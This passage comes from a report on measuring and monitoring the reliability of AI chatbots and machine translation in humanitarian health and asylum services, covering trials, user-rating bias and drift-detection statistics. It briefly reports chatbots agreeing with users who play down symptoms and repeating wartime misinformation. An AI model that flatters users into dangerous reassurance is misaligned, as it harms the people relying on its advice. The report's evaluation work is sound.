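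A reviewer who reads only the health worker's notes can check whether the plan fits them. If the health worker never noticed a stiff neck, the notes won't mention it, and a thorough plan for a simple fever will look excellent. Reviewers of chatbot logs have the same problem, because they know the user's situation only from what the user typed.

The health workers overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. They followed about a third of the recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. This suggests that agencies may not be able to rely on staff to catch the AI's mistakes.

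### Human approval at Signpost

The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, runs Signpost, which gives displaced people information about services such as shelter and legal help. *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (The Star, November 2024) reported that Signpost was testing chatbots in 11 languages in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy. According to ABC News, local organisations vetted the information.

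Signpost AI, the project's AI programme, set out four dimensions of a good reply:

- *Trauma-informed*: the reply is supportive and matches the person's tone.
- *Client-centred*: it is clear, easy to understand and specific to the person's main concern.
- *Safety*: it avoids opinions and stereotypes, protects confidentiality and refers serious cases to an expert.
- *Managing expectations*: it is honest about what the chatbot can do and doesn't order people around.

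The team added the last dimension after protection officers noticed that the chatbots were giving commands. It also considered accuracy, but decided that the four dimensions covered some of the other factors it had discussed. Without a separate accuracy dimension, a kind, clear reply could score well on all four even if it gave an asylum seeker 30 days to appeal when the law allows 15. The rule against commands would also suit a health service poorly, because "Go to hospital now" is sometimes the only right answer there.

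The International Rescue Committee reports that in early pilots, the systems met its quality standards roughly 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but staff had to review replies before sending them. The organisation then built a new platform with stronger checks, which is meant to reply directly only where it has proved reliable. It has piloted agents in eight countries, and some of these agents deal directly with users.

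The IRC's account omits the number of replies behind the 75%, the pass mark, who rated the replies, and any results by language. Results in a language such as Dari could therefore be much worse than the average. It also omits how many bad drafts the reviewers let through, so the quality of the replies people received is unknown.

Other published figures describe reach. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a project page from data.org, which supported the work, lists 9,202 people served and 99% uptime. ICTworks' *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (2026) gives 1.9 million users served. The two user totals presumably count different things, and neither measures how many answers were right.

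Human approval can produce much better data than this, because every correction shows what was wrong with a draft. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a tool that summarises calls for helpline counsellors, who can edit the result. Its developers tracked the edits, accuracy ratings and the time counsellors spent on paperwork after each call. An unedited draft is harder to interpret, since the counsellor may have approved it or just been busy. Evaluators can check by putting some drafts with deliberate errors in the queue, blocking them from going out, and counting how many the staff catch.

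### Staged release and sampled logs

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, released its AI tool, AI Consult, in stages. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The first version, released in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda then audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, the tool could still give harmful advice in up to 3% of cases.

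Testing the next version with clinicians revealed problems that stored notes would not have shown. When the tool showed its warning only after the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan, and changing it was awkward. In another test, dismissing one warning triggered the next, which taught clinicians to ignore them. Penda fixed both problems and then gave the tool to half of its clinicians.

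Once a system is answering people directly, the team can review samples of its logs. MATRI's team does this every week, looking for missed emergencies, unnecessary warnings and technical faults. The team uses these reviews to find problems to fix and doesn't treat the results as an error rate, partly because clinicians don't confirm the risk labels.

The largest example of expert grading comes from Nepal. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, recruited 9,035 people between October 2023 and February 2024 to put questions to GPT-3.5, with or without a collection of health documents. Four experts in reproductive health graded the answers to 14,132 questions, mostly in Nepali. They rated 62.1% of the answers accurate, but only 35.1% "proper". A proper answer also had to be complete, relevant, safe, not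 too long and in the same language as the question, among other criteria.

Checking only accuracy would have missed nearly half of the unsatisfactory answers, or about 27% of all answers. But the grades reflect the whole service, not just the model. A length limit cut off 65% of replies mid-sentence, which probably made many of them incomplete.

Sharma and colleagues write that 74.0% of all responses were incomplete, which can't be true if 35.1% were proper. The figures for the five usability problems add up to exactly 100%, so 74.0% is probably the share of recorded problems that concerned completeness.

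Expert grading at this scale takes a lot of work, and usually only one expert graded each conversation. Two experts graded a shared sample of 100 questions and agreed well on accuracy (kappa = 0.76). GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the 35.1% figure isn't a useful estimate for current models. The grading method is still useful, particularly its separate labels for accuracy, completeness and language.

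### Does more use mean better health?

Since 27 February 2026, MATRI's partners have randomly assigned new users either to MATRI or to the platform's older question-answering system. In a randomised comparison, the two groups should be alike on average, so the system is the likely cause of any large difference between them. The results for the first 14 days, leaving out greetings and one-word acknowledgements, were:

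| | MATRI | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 14,961 | 15,038 |
| Sent at least one message | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Messages per assigned user | 1.137 | 0.725 |
| Messages per active user | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Messages about maternal health per assigned user | 0.754 | 0.465 |

Users assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many messages as the comparison group, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Messages about maternal health rose by a similar proportion, so the increase wasn't just chat. Most of the difference came from active users writing more. After 30 days, about 25% of each group had sent a message, so MATRI hardly changed how many people used the service.

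The number of messages doesn't measure whether women were healthier. Suppose one woman reports heavy bleeding, is told to go to hospital and goes. Another gets a vague answer, asks four more times and stays at home. The second woman has sent five messages and the first only one, so counting messages would rank the worse outcome higher. People might also write more because the chatbot invites questions or because they didn't understand its first answer.

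Jha and colleagues acknowledge that greater engagement doesn't establish better knowledge, behaviour or health. To show a benefit, a trial would have to measure something like antenatal visits, or the time between a danger sign and treatment. They plan to study outcomes and mention a separate prospective trial with ethical approval. The published pilot results don't compare languages, so they can't show whether Assamese speakers used MATRI as much as Hindi speakers did.

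### Trials that measure errors and outcomes

The two Penda studies show that results depend on the choice of measure. In the staged release, which covered 39,849 visits, independent doctors reviewed a sample of notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. GPT-4.1's review found 22% fewer treatment errors, so using it in place of the doctors would have made the tool look better. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues work for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, which makes the tool's model.

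A more rigorous test of outcomes followed in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether treatment had failed. Within 14 days, it had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without the tool.

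The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the tool, but the two groups of clinicians saw patients at different clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

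Experts who reviewed the notes did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) puts this finding in its headline. The Nigerian study is a reason to be careful about that claim, because the notes there improved much more than the care did. The Kenyan trial also found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

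A tool can help individual patients even when the average outcome barely changes. A Penda clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her act on an unusual sound in a baby's heart, which turned out to be a defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A 14-day trial might miss the benefit of finding such a defect early. But a story like this can't show how often the tool's advice misleads clinicians. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings in the trial judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

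The tool did not appear to cause any serious harm in the trial, but Agweyu and colleagues note that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients, so an aid agency with a few thousand users can't expect to do it alone.

These trials took place in clinics with few resources, which isn't the same as testing AI in a language with little data. AI Consult worked from notes written by trained clinicians, and patients never saw it. Clinicians in Kenya usually write their notes in English, so if a mother described her child's fever in Swahili, the clinician translated her words before AI Consult received them. In Kano, where most people speak Hausa, health workers played a similar role. A chatbot that talks to patients directly has to understand them without that help, and neither the Kenyan nor the Nigerian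 results show how well it would do.

### Who is missing from the ratings and logs?

User ratings can make a system look better than it is, because people who got a bad answer may be less likely to leave one. Imagine that a chatbot helps 700 of 1,000 users, and that 20% of those it helps leave a rating, compared with 5% of the rest:

| | Users | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 700 | 140 positive |
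| Not helped | 300 | 15 negative |

A chatbot could have a 90% approval rating even though it failed 30% of its users. Users also may not know when an answer is wrong. Someone who gets a false asylum deadline in perfect Tigrinya may leave a positive rating and discover the error weeks later.

Users may even prefer a dangerous answer. Mittal and colleagues point out that someone who has just played down a symptom will probably welcome a chatbot that agrees, and they cite research in which people rated agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy. Ratings can also fail to reflect real improvements. Patients at Penda were equally satisfied with or without the tool, even though the notes had improved.

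Silent users don't appear in ratings or logs. Nearly four in five of the people assigned to MATRI sent nothing substantive in two weeks. Some probably had no questions, but others may have been unable to read the messages or afraid to ask. Jha and colleagues included them in the totals per assigned user, which is the right way to count engagement but doesn't show why they were silent.

Results can also leave out people who give up. In Nepal, the researchers excluded 1,785 conversations that ended after the person had filled in their details, another 357 in which the chatbot stopped responding, and other very short conversations. Excluding them makes sense for grading answers, but the 35.1% figure therefore misses people whom the service failed completely.

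The setting also affects what people ask. The Nepali users took part in group workshops, where others could see their screens and staff suggested topics. Sexual violence was the least discussed of 32 topics, but this does not show that few users needed help with it or that the chatbot would handle such questions safely.

Shared phones cause a different problem. During the Kenyan simulations, all the users wrote from one WhatsApp number, and the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. It addressed a farmer as a new mother because the previous user had been one. The same could happen to a family that shares a phone, and a wrong assumption about who is pregnant could change the medical advice. The logs would also count the family as one user. A woman whose husband reads the messages may never ask about violence or contraception.

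A lack of complaints is also weak evidence. A refugee may worry that complaining will affect their case, or may not know that the reply came from a machine. The complaint form may be in a language they can't read.

An agency can reduce these biases by contacting a random sample of everyone who was offered the service, including people who never wrote or who stopped after one message. A caller who speaks the person's language could ask what the chatbot told them to do and what they did, which would reveal more than asking whether they were satisfied. This kind of follow-up is possible on a large scale. The Kenyan trial had about 9,700 patients, all of whom had agreed to be contacted, and lost touch with only 90. But 61 of those 90 were in the AI group. There were only 102 treatment failures in that group and 94 in the other, so a few unrecorded failures among the missing patients could have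 changed the comparison.

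## How is reliability tracked when conditions change?

An agency can track a system by rerunning the same test messages every day and having speakers of the language review a fresh sample of real ones. Together, these two checks usually show whether accuracy has fallen and why, but at 20 reviews a day it takes about ten days to confirm a moderate fall. In a crisis, the correct answers also change quickly. The best chatbots of early 2026 correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news, but they did worse in Hindi, and much worse when the question contained a mistake.

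### Why did the score fall?

Suppose a chatbot answers questions from people displaced by a flood, and reviewers judged 90% of its answers correct last week but only 80% this week. Four different changes could cause the same fall:

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The users and their messages | People who used to ask about schools now ask about cholera | Compare accuracy within each topic and language |
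| The facts | A shelter closes, and the chatbot still sends people there | Have someone local recheck the answer key |
| The model | The provider updates it overnight, and it starts refusing questions about bleeding | Resend old messages and compare the answers |
| The reviewers | A strict nurse replaces a lenient one | Have the new nurse grade old answers without seeing the earlier verdicts |

A change in the mix of questions can lower a chatbot's overall accuracy even if it answers each kind of question as well as before. Suppose it gets 95% of routine questions and 70% of medical questions right. If medical questions rise from 20% of the traffic to 60%, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Users get wrong answers more often, but going back to the previous model wouldn't help them.

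Reference answers go out of date when the facts change. If a chatbot with web search correctly reports that a shelter has closed, its response will be graded as wrong against an outdated answer. Any reference answer with an address, deadline or phone number therefore needs a date by which someone must recheck it.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that providers can update a model's weights, search index or safety filters without changing its name. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds connected tools and refusal rules to the list of things that can change. An agency can't see most of these changes directly, so it needs to store its test messages and the dated answers to them.

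The reviewer check probably takes the least work. If the old nurse accepted 36 of 40 answers and the new nurse accepts only 32 of the same 40, the new nurse's stricter standard could explain the whole drop in the acceptance rate.

### Fixed messages and fresh samples

A fixed set might contain 100 messages in each language, with answers that speakers of that language have agreed on. Software sends the messages to the chatbot every morning. Because the messages stay the same, a lower score can't come from a change in what users ask. If the correct answers are short, such as a phone number or an urgency label, software can also do most of the marking.

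Using the same messages each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the score falls overnight from 90 to 80 because 12 right answers became wrong and 2 wrong answers became right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

Some answers will change even when the model hasn't. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The team should therefore run the fixed set several times on the first day to learn how many answers normally vary.

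For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and staff graded the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Twenty-two questions are too few for a precise error rate, but asking them daily can show when an answer changes. Monthly reruns could similarly have shown when Google's Somali scores fell and recovered.

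An agency needs both a fixed test set and fresh samples of real messages. A fixed set misses anything its writers didn't anticipate. If it was written before the flood, it may contain no questions about cholera, and the chatbot could keep scoring 90% on it while failing half the people who ask about cholera. A random sample of yesterday's messages would include the new topic, along with new slang and spellings. But fresh samples need new human judgements every day, and a lower score could just mean that the messages were harder.

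### How long does it take to notice a fall?

To compare accuracy in two periods, the number of labelled answers needed in each is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies before and after the fall. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% *power*). For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196.

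| Fall in accuracy | Labelled answers in each period | Days at 20 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 682 | 34 |
| 90% to 80% | 196 | 10 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 3 |
| 90% to 60% | 29 | 1.5 |

If the chatbot sends 1,000 answers a day, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% means 100 extra wrong answers a day, or about 1,000 before the comparison is complete. If the 20 daily reviews are split equally among four languages, detecting the same fall in one of them takes 40 days. If a reviewer sees the chatbot tell a bleeding woman to stay at home, the team should act on that answer the same day, without waiting for statistics.

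Machine labels could shorten the delay. Prediction-powered inference corrects a model judge's scores with a few expert labels, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts it to monitoring over time. In a simulated decline, more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates of how badly the monitored model was performing, so weak judges would probably help less. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for disagreement between predictions. It needs no new labels but, like other such methods, depends on assumptions.

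### How can a team check every day?

Checking more often can reveal a problem sooner, but it also raises more false alarms. If a team tests each day's new sample with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With four languages tested separately, it is over 99%. Staff may start ignoring alarms after a few false ones.

#### Control charts

A *control chart* plots daily results against a limit that chance should rarely cross. To set one up, the team:

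1. Measures normal accuracy over several weeks, say 90%.
2. Calculates how much a daily score varies by chance. With 20 reviews, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 percentage points.
3. Draws a limit three standard errors below normal, at about 70%.
4. Investigates any day below the limit, which here means seven or more errors.

This chart gives a false alarm about once in 400 days. But if accuracy falls to 80%, each day has only a 9% chance of crossing the limit, so the chart takes between 11 and 12 days on average to signal the drop.

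Without a set limit for what counts as a real change, people can easily misread ordinary variation. Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 150 questions a day, and its daily accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. With that many questions and an average accuracy of 85%, chance alone would produce the same variation.

#### Adding up small shortfalls

A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, detects moderate falls in accuracy faster because it carries evidence over from one day to the next. The chatbot should make about two errors in 20 answers at 90% accuracy and four at 80%. Each day, the team adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts an allowance of three, the midpoint between two and four. If the total falls below zero, the team resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches six.

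In this example, accuracy falls from day 4:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 20 answers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

No single day has seven errors, so the control chart would have missed the fall, but the CUSUM raises an alarm on day 8. With these settings, it gives a false alarm about once every two years and detects a fall to 80% after about six days on average. That's faster than the ten days in the earlier calculation partly because the CUSUM treats the normal rate of 90% as known. If the team got that rate wrong, the CUSUM will give too many alarms or too few.

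*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested the Page-Hinkley test, a closely related method, and a comparison of successive batches on records from two brands. The monitoring detected a real shift at one brand and raised no false alarm at the other. Two brands are too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur elsewhere.

#### Limiting false alarms over the whole period

A team can also limit the chance of any false alarm across all planned checks to 5%. The simplest way is to divide the 5% equally among the checks, so each of 30 daily tests has a false-alarm rate of 0.17%. This makes real declines harder to detect.

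A *sequential test* lets the team check accuracy after every answer. The team starts with a score of 1. It doubles the score for each wrong answer, because errors are twice as likely at 80% accuracy as at 90%, and multiplies it by 8/9 for each right answer, because right answers are 8/9 as likely. If true accuracy is still at least 90%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, or 5%, however often the team checks.

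At 80% accuracy, a typical day multiplies the score by 2.4, so it passes 20 on the fourth day. A typical day at 90% accuracy cuts the score roughly in half. After ten such days it is about 0.0006, and it would then take about 12 days at 80% to reach 20. Restarting the score at 1 whenever it drops below 1 prevents this delay, and a CUSUM does essentially the same thing by resetting to zero. But a test that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alarm, so the team has to choose how often it can tolerate one.

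### How accurate are chatbots on breaking events?

The most detailed evidence comes from Suzgun and colleagues' live test on 9–22 February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash used new BBC articles to write 25 five-option multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions. Accuracy by chatbot ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an old model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy by language was between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but only 79.3% in Hindi, where every chatbot did worst.

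The chatbots seemed to understand the Hindi questions but often searched badly. One BBC Hindi article reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but models answered from English pages that put the share at 10% to 12%. Across all languages, 71.5% of the errors came from finding nothing useful or finding a source with different details.

Some of the Hindi gap has other causes. BBC Hindi published more local stories, which were harder in every language, and all the searches came from US servers, which may have favoured English pages. Other features made the test easier. BBC stories are unusually easy to find online, and the questions came with answer options. When the team removed those options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The test didn't include Somali, Amharic or Tigrinya, which have much less online news than Hindi.

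People in an emergency often have a detail wrong, so the team also wrote English questions with a false premise. One asked about six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and a tempting option used the article's description of the nine victims. This time there were six options, including one for insufficient information:

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions, all languages | Questions with a false premise | False premise noticed |
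|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

A fixed test set with only well-formed questions would miss this weakness. The false-premise percentages come from a few days of deliberately misleading questions, so they don't show how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer.

#### Rumours in wartime

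Chatbots also have high error rates in tests based on rumours. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims about events such as the Israel–Iran war and counted how often they repeated a claim or declined to answer. NewsGuard reported a 40% failure rate, which it blamed on false claims spreading before accurate reporting was available.

Answers can also change within minutes. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined how X's chatbot handled posts such as an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which was viewed over 6.8 million times. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok alternated between denying that the airport had been destroyed and confirming strike damage, sometimes within the same minute. During the war that began in February 2026, Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* found that Grok's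 answers in Persian and English were inconsistent.

Full Fact (2026) asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims just before publishing its own fact checks, and again afterwards. It reported 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. These figures can't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't report the total number of questions, and one listed error can cover several models. The repeated questions are more informative, because they show that some chatbots used the new fact check to correct their answers while others repeated the mistake. Grok corrected one false claim about Zohran Mamdani, then denied that he was mayor of New York.

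Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI said that the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. An agency should therefore test the version its users get.

Some evidence suggests that results had improved by August 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while AI summaries above search results did worse. But NPR used different questions from NewsGuard's 2025 audit, so comparing the two can't establish how much chatbots improved.

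### Do local sources make an answer more accurate?

In August 2026, African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* reported an audit of 1,083 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave when asked about humanitarian crises in ten African countries. Only 60 citations (5.5%) came from organisations based in the country under discussion, while 68.8% came from the United Nations or other multilateral bodies.

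Kenya accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations, perhaps partly because many aid organisations have regional offices in Nairobi. Somalia had one, Sudan had none, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had none in 100 citations. A follow-up, *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (2026), found that 28 of the 33 answers with a local source also cited a UN body.

All the questions were in English, which probably made French, Portuguese and Arabic sources harder to find. Some platforms also showed only some of their sources, but the share of local citations was similar in ChatGPT's complete results, at 7.2%. The audit doesn't show how many suitable local sources existed.

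It also didn't measure accuracy. A UN report may contain figures that local health workers collected, and a local organisation may publish an outdated figure. A chatbot can misread either source. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Claude never cited the BBC but correctly answered 90% of the questions about BBC stories.

Where a source comes from can still help explain errors, as the Hindi example shows. A chatbot that relies on a monthly UN summary may miss that a clinic closed this morning. To find out whether local sources help, an evaluator could have residents check answers against current conditions, then compare accuracy with and without local citations.

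### What does official guidance recommend?

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works, the infrastructure it runs on, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects.

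The report mainly describes unsolved problems, so an agency can't use it as a monitoring procedure. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards, good ground truth and ways to keep up with vendors' releases. One said it was unclear what to do when monitoring finds an anomaly.

An agency can decide before launch how it will respond when monitoring finds a problem. After an alarm, it could send every reply in the affected language to a human reviewer until the team finds the cause. If it confirms that an answer was dangerous, it could suspend that topic immediately. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists similar responses, including audits and switching to a fallback.

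#### Reports in the users' languages

Samples will miss most rare errors, so users also need a way to report them. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a problem if it's too much work or they don't know they can. They also cite concerns that incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Journalists would probably never report a mistranslated notice in one reception centre.

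A useful reporting system would accept text and voice messages in every language the chatbot serves. Someone who speaks the language should review the original report, because the faulty translation system may drop the same "not" that the person is complaining about. The record should include the question, the answer, the time and the model version, but staff should limit who can see it. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and other details in incident reports could help someone identify a user, which could be dangerous for a refugee.

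If no reports arrive in Tigrinya, the agency can check whether the reporting system works by having a Tigrinya speaker submit a test report each month and timing the response. Once staff confirm a real error and remove personal details, they can add the message to the fixed set, so the team will notice if the error returns.

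## Does testing before deployment predict performance in an emergency?

Testing before deployment only partly predicts performance in an emergency. It can show fairly reliably that a system is unusable in a language, but it is much worse at predicting how accurate the system will be in use or whether people will get the right help from it. The evidence comes from everyday services and experiments, because accuracy is hard to measure during a disaster.

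### What could a test predict?

Suppose an agency tests two translation tools on 100 notices, then checks another 100 from each tool during a flood:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the test | 90 | 80 |
| Correct during the flood | 70 | 60 |
| Most common error in the test | Awkward grammar | Awkward grammar |
| Most common error during the flood | Wrong place names | Wrong place names |

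The test predicted which tool would do better, since A scored higher both times, but it didn't predict the 20-point drop in each tool's score. It also didn't reveal the failures with place names, which had caused little trouble before the flood.

To choose between A and B, the agency only needs the test to rank them correctly. It needs an accurate score to decide how many interpreters to keep on call, and it needs to know what kinds of errors to expect so it can tell staff what to check before they send a notice. The kinds of errors can change even if the score doesn't. If A had got 90 notices right both times, but its ten errors had been clumsy sentences in the test and wrong shelter addresses in the flood, the score would not have shown that the errors had become more serious.

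### Notices in Belgian asylum centres

MaTIAS is similar to the tap water notice example. It lets staff in Belgian reception centres write a notice in Dutch, French or English and send it to residents over WhatsApp in 14 other languages. Ghent University developed it with Fedasil, the federal agency that receives asylum seekers. The notices cover practical matters such as appointments, activities and repairs, and staff use other language support for sensitive conversations.

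#### Choosing the translation system

*Machine Translation to Inform Asylum Seekers* (Macken, van Hest and colleagues, 2025) describes two automatic tests. In 2024 the team translated 577 sentences from Fedasil's website into 11 languages with Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, ModernMT and a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. Google ranked first overall, followed by Microsoft, ModernMT and NLLB.

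The other test used text closer to what staff write. After observing four centres, the researchers listed about 400 messages and kept 200, chosen for variety, frequency and length. Professional translators put these into all 14 languages. Half of the messages went into a translation memory, a store of earlier translations that ModernMT can draw on, and the other half became the test. With the memory, ModernMT had the highest score in nine languages, Google in three and Microsoft in one. (The published counts leave one language out.)

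An agency would have picked Google based on the website sentences, but ModernMT based on the messages. However, the team changed the text and added the memory at the same time, so the memory may explain the new ranking more than the messages do. The test may also have overstated ModernMT's performance, because the messages in its memory came from the same list as the ones it had to translate. The memory might help much less with a notice about a new kind of problem, such as contaminated water.

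#### Two rounds of human review

De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *MaTIAS*, report what happened next. In May and June 2025, 28 language experts, or two per language on average, assessed translations of 90 messages from the fieldwork. Macken, Fonteyne and colleagues published that evaluation in *La traducció automàtica en centres d’acollida* (2025). The team introduced the tool at seven centres that autumn. In March 2026, experts reviewed 40 messages that staff had written while using it, in each of five languages:

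| Language | 2025 test | 2026 review of real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | Weak | Very poor, often losing the core meaning |
| Somali | Weak | Acceptable, but sometimes took effort to understand |
| Persian | Weak | Acceptable, but sometimes took effort to understand |
| Arabic | Not named as weak | Acceptable, but sometimes took effort to understand |
| Pashto | Not named as weak | Too formal and far from the spoken language |

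The 2025 test correctly predicted the most serious failure. De Wilde and colleagues conclude that the Tigrinya translations were too poor to use. Bansal and colleagues' scores would have been a similar warning about other products, since the best system they tested had a BLEU score of only 7 when translating from English into Ethiopian Tigrinya. The problem with Pashto seems to have been discovered only with the real messages.

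Ratings for Somali and Persian rose from weak to acceptable, but we can't tell why from the two reviews. Staff may have written simpler messages than the ones in the test, ModernMT may have improved between the reviews, or the 2026 reviewers may have been more lenient. Each language had only one reviewer in 2026, so one person's standards could account for the whole change. The sample was also small. Even if the Persian reviewer had approved all 40 messages, up to about 7% of the Persian translations staff send could still be bad.

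De Wilde and colleagues don't publish numerical results for the 2026 review, so readers can't tell whether the test predicted the score. They also can't tell whether the ranking of systems held, because the experts saw only ModernMT's output. Running the same 40 messages through Google and Microsoft would have shown whether it did, and would have required another 80 ratings per language.

The experts had found Tigrinya weak before the rollout, but it was still among the six languages that staff translated into most often. De Wilde and colleagues don't explain why the prototype still offered it, though one reason may be that the project needed real messages to study. In an ordinary service, predicting that a language will perform poorly is useful only if someone has agreed beforehand to switch it off.

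#### Why were the residents so positive?

Most residents said the system was clear, user-friendly and accessible, even though Tigrinya notices often lost their meaning. There are several possible explanations for this discrepancy.

The published feedback isn't broken down by language. French and English were among the most common target languages, so people who received good French translations may have outnumbered those who received bad Tigrinya ones. Centre staff collected the answers, and residents who depend on them for a room and a place in a language class may not have wanted to criticise the staff's new tool. According to the 2025 description, residents would receive the original message along with the translation, so a Tigrinya speaker with some English could have worked out the meaning. Some registered residents didn't read the messages, so they had little basis for judging the translations.

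*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) points out that non-expert users may also struggle to judge how reliable a translation is. After a translated notice about repairs, asking users "When will the water be off?" would have tested the translation better than asking them whether the system was clear.

The employees' feedback, from 13 interviews and nine survey responses, has the same limit. Employees could judge how easy it was to register residents and send a message, but they probably could not judge the message's content in Somali.

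### What happens when emergencies are rare?

A test can measure a system's error rates correctly and still give a misleading score, because some scores, such as precision, depend on the proportion of emergencies in the test. For example, *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) evaluates MATRI, an Indian maternal-health chatbot that screens messages for danger signs. The paper reports a recall of 88.5% and a precision of 90.9% on 450 test messages, of which 270 (60%) called for urgent care. The false-alarm rate was 13.3% (24 of the other 180).

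In real use, far fewer messages are emergencies. Jha and colleagues don't report the true share, so assume that it is 4%. With the same error rates, 10,000 messages would give:

| | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 354 | 1,280 |
| No warning | 46 | 8,320 |

Only 354 of the 1,634 warnings would be right, a precision of about 22%. The general formula, with π for the share of emergencies, is:

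Precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

If 1% of messages were emergencies, precision would be 6%. If a flood or an outbreak raised that share to 20%, precision would be 62%, but the service would also send about 2,800 warnings for every 10,000 messages instead of 1,600. So precision could rise in a crisis while the clinics receiving the patients became much busier.

The share of emergencies can also change which system has the higher F1. Suppose one triage system catches 95% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 20%, and another catches 85% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a test with 60% emergencies, the more sensitive system scores slightly higher, 0.91 against 0.90. With 4% emergencies, it scores 0.28 against 0.56. A team choosing by F1 would therefore pick a different system in each case, although the systems themselves are the same.

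#### Did real questions set off as many warnings?

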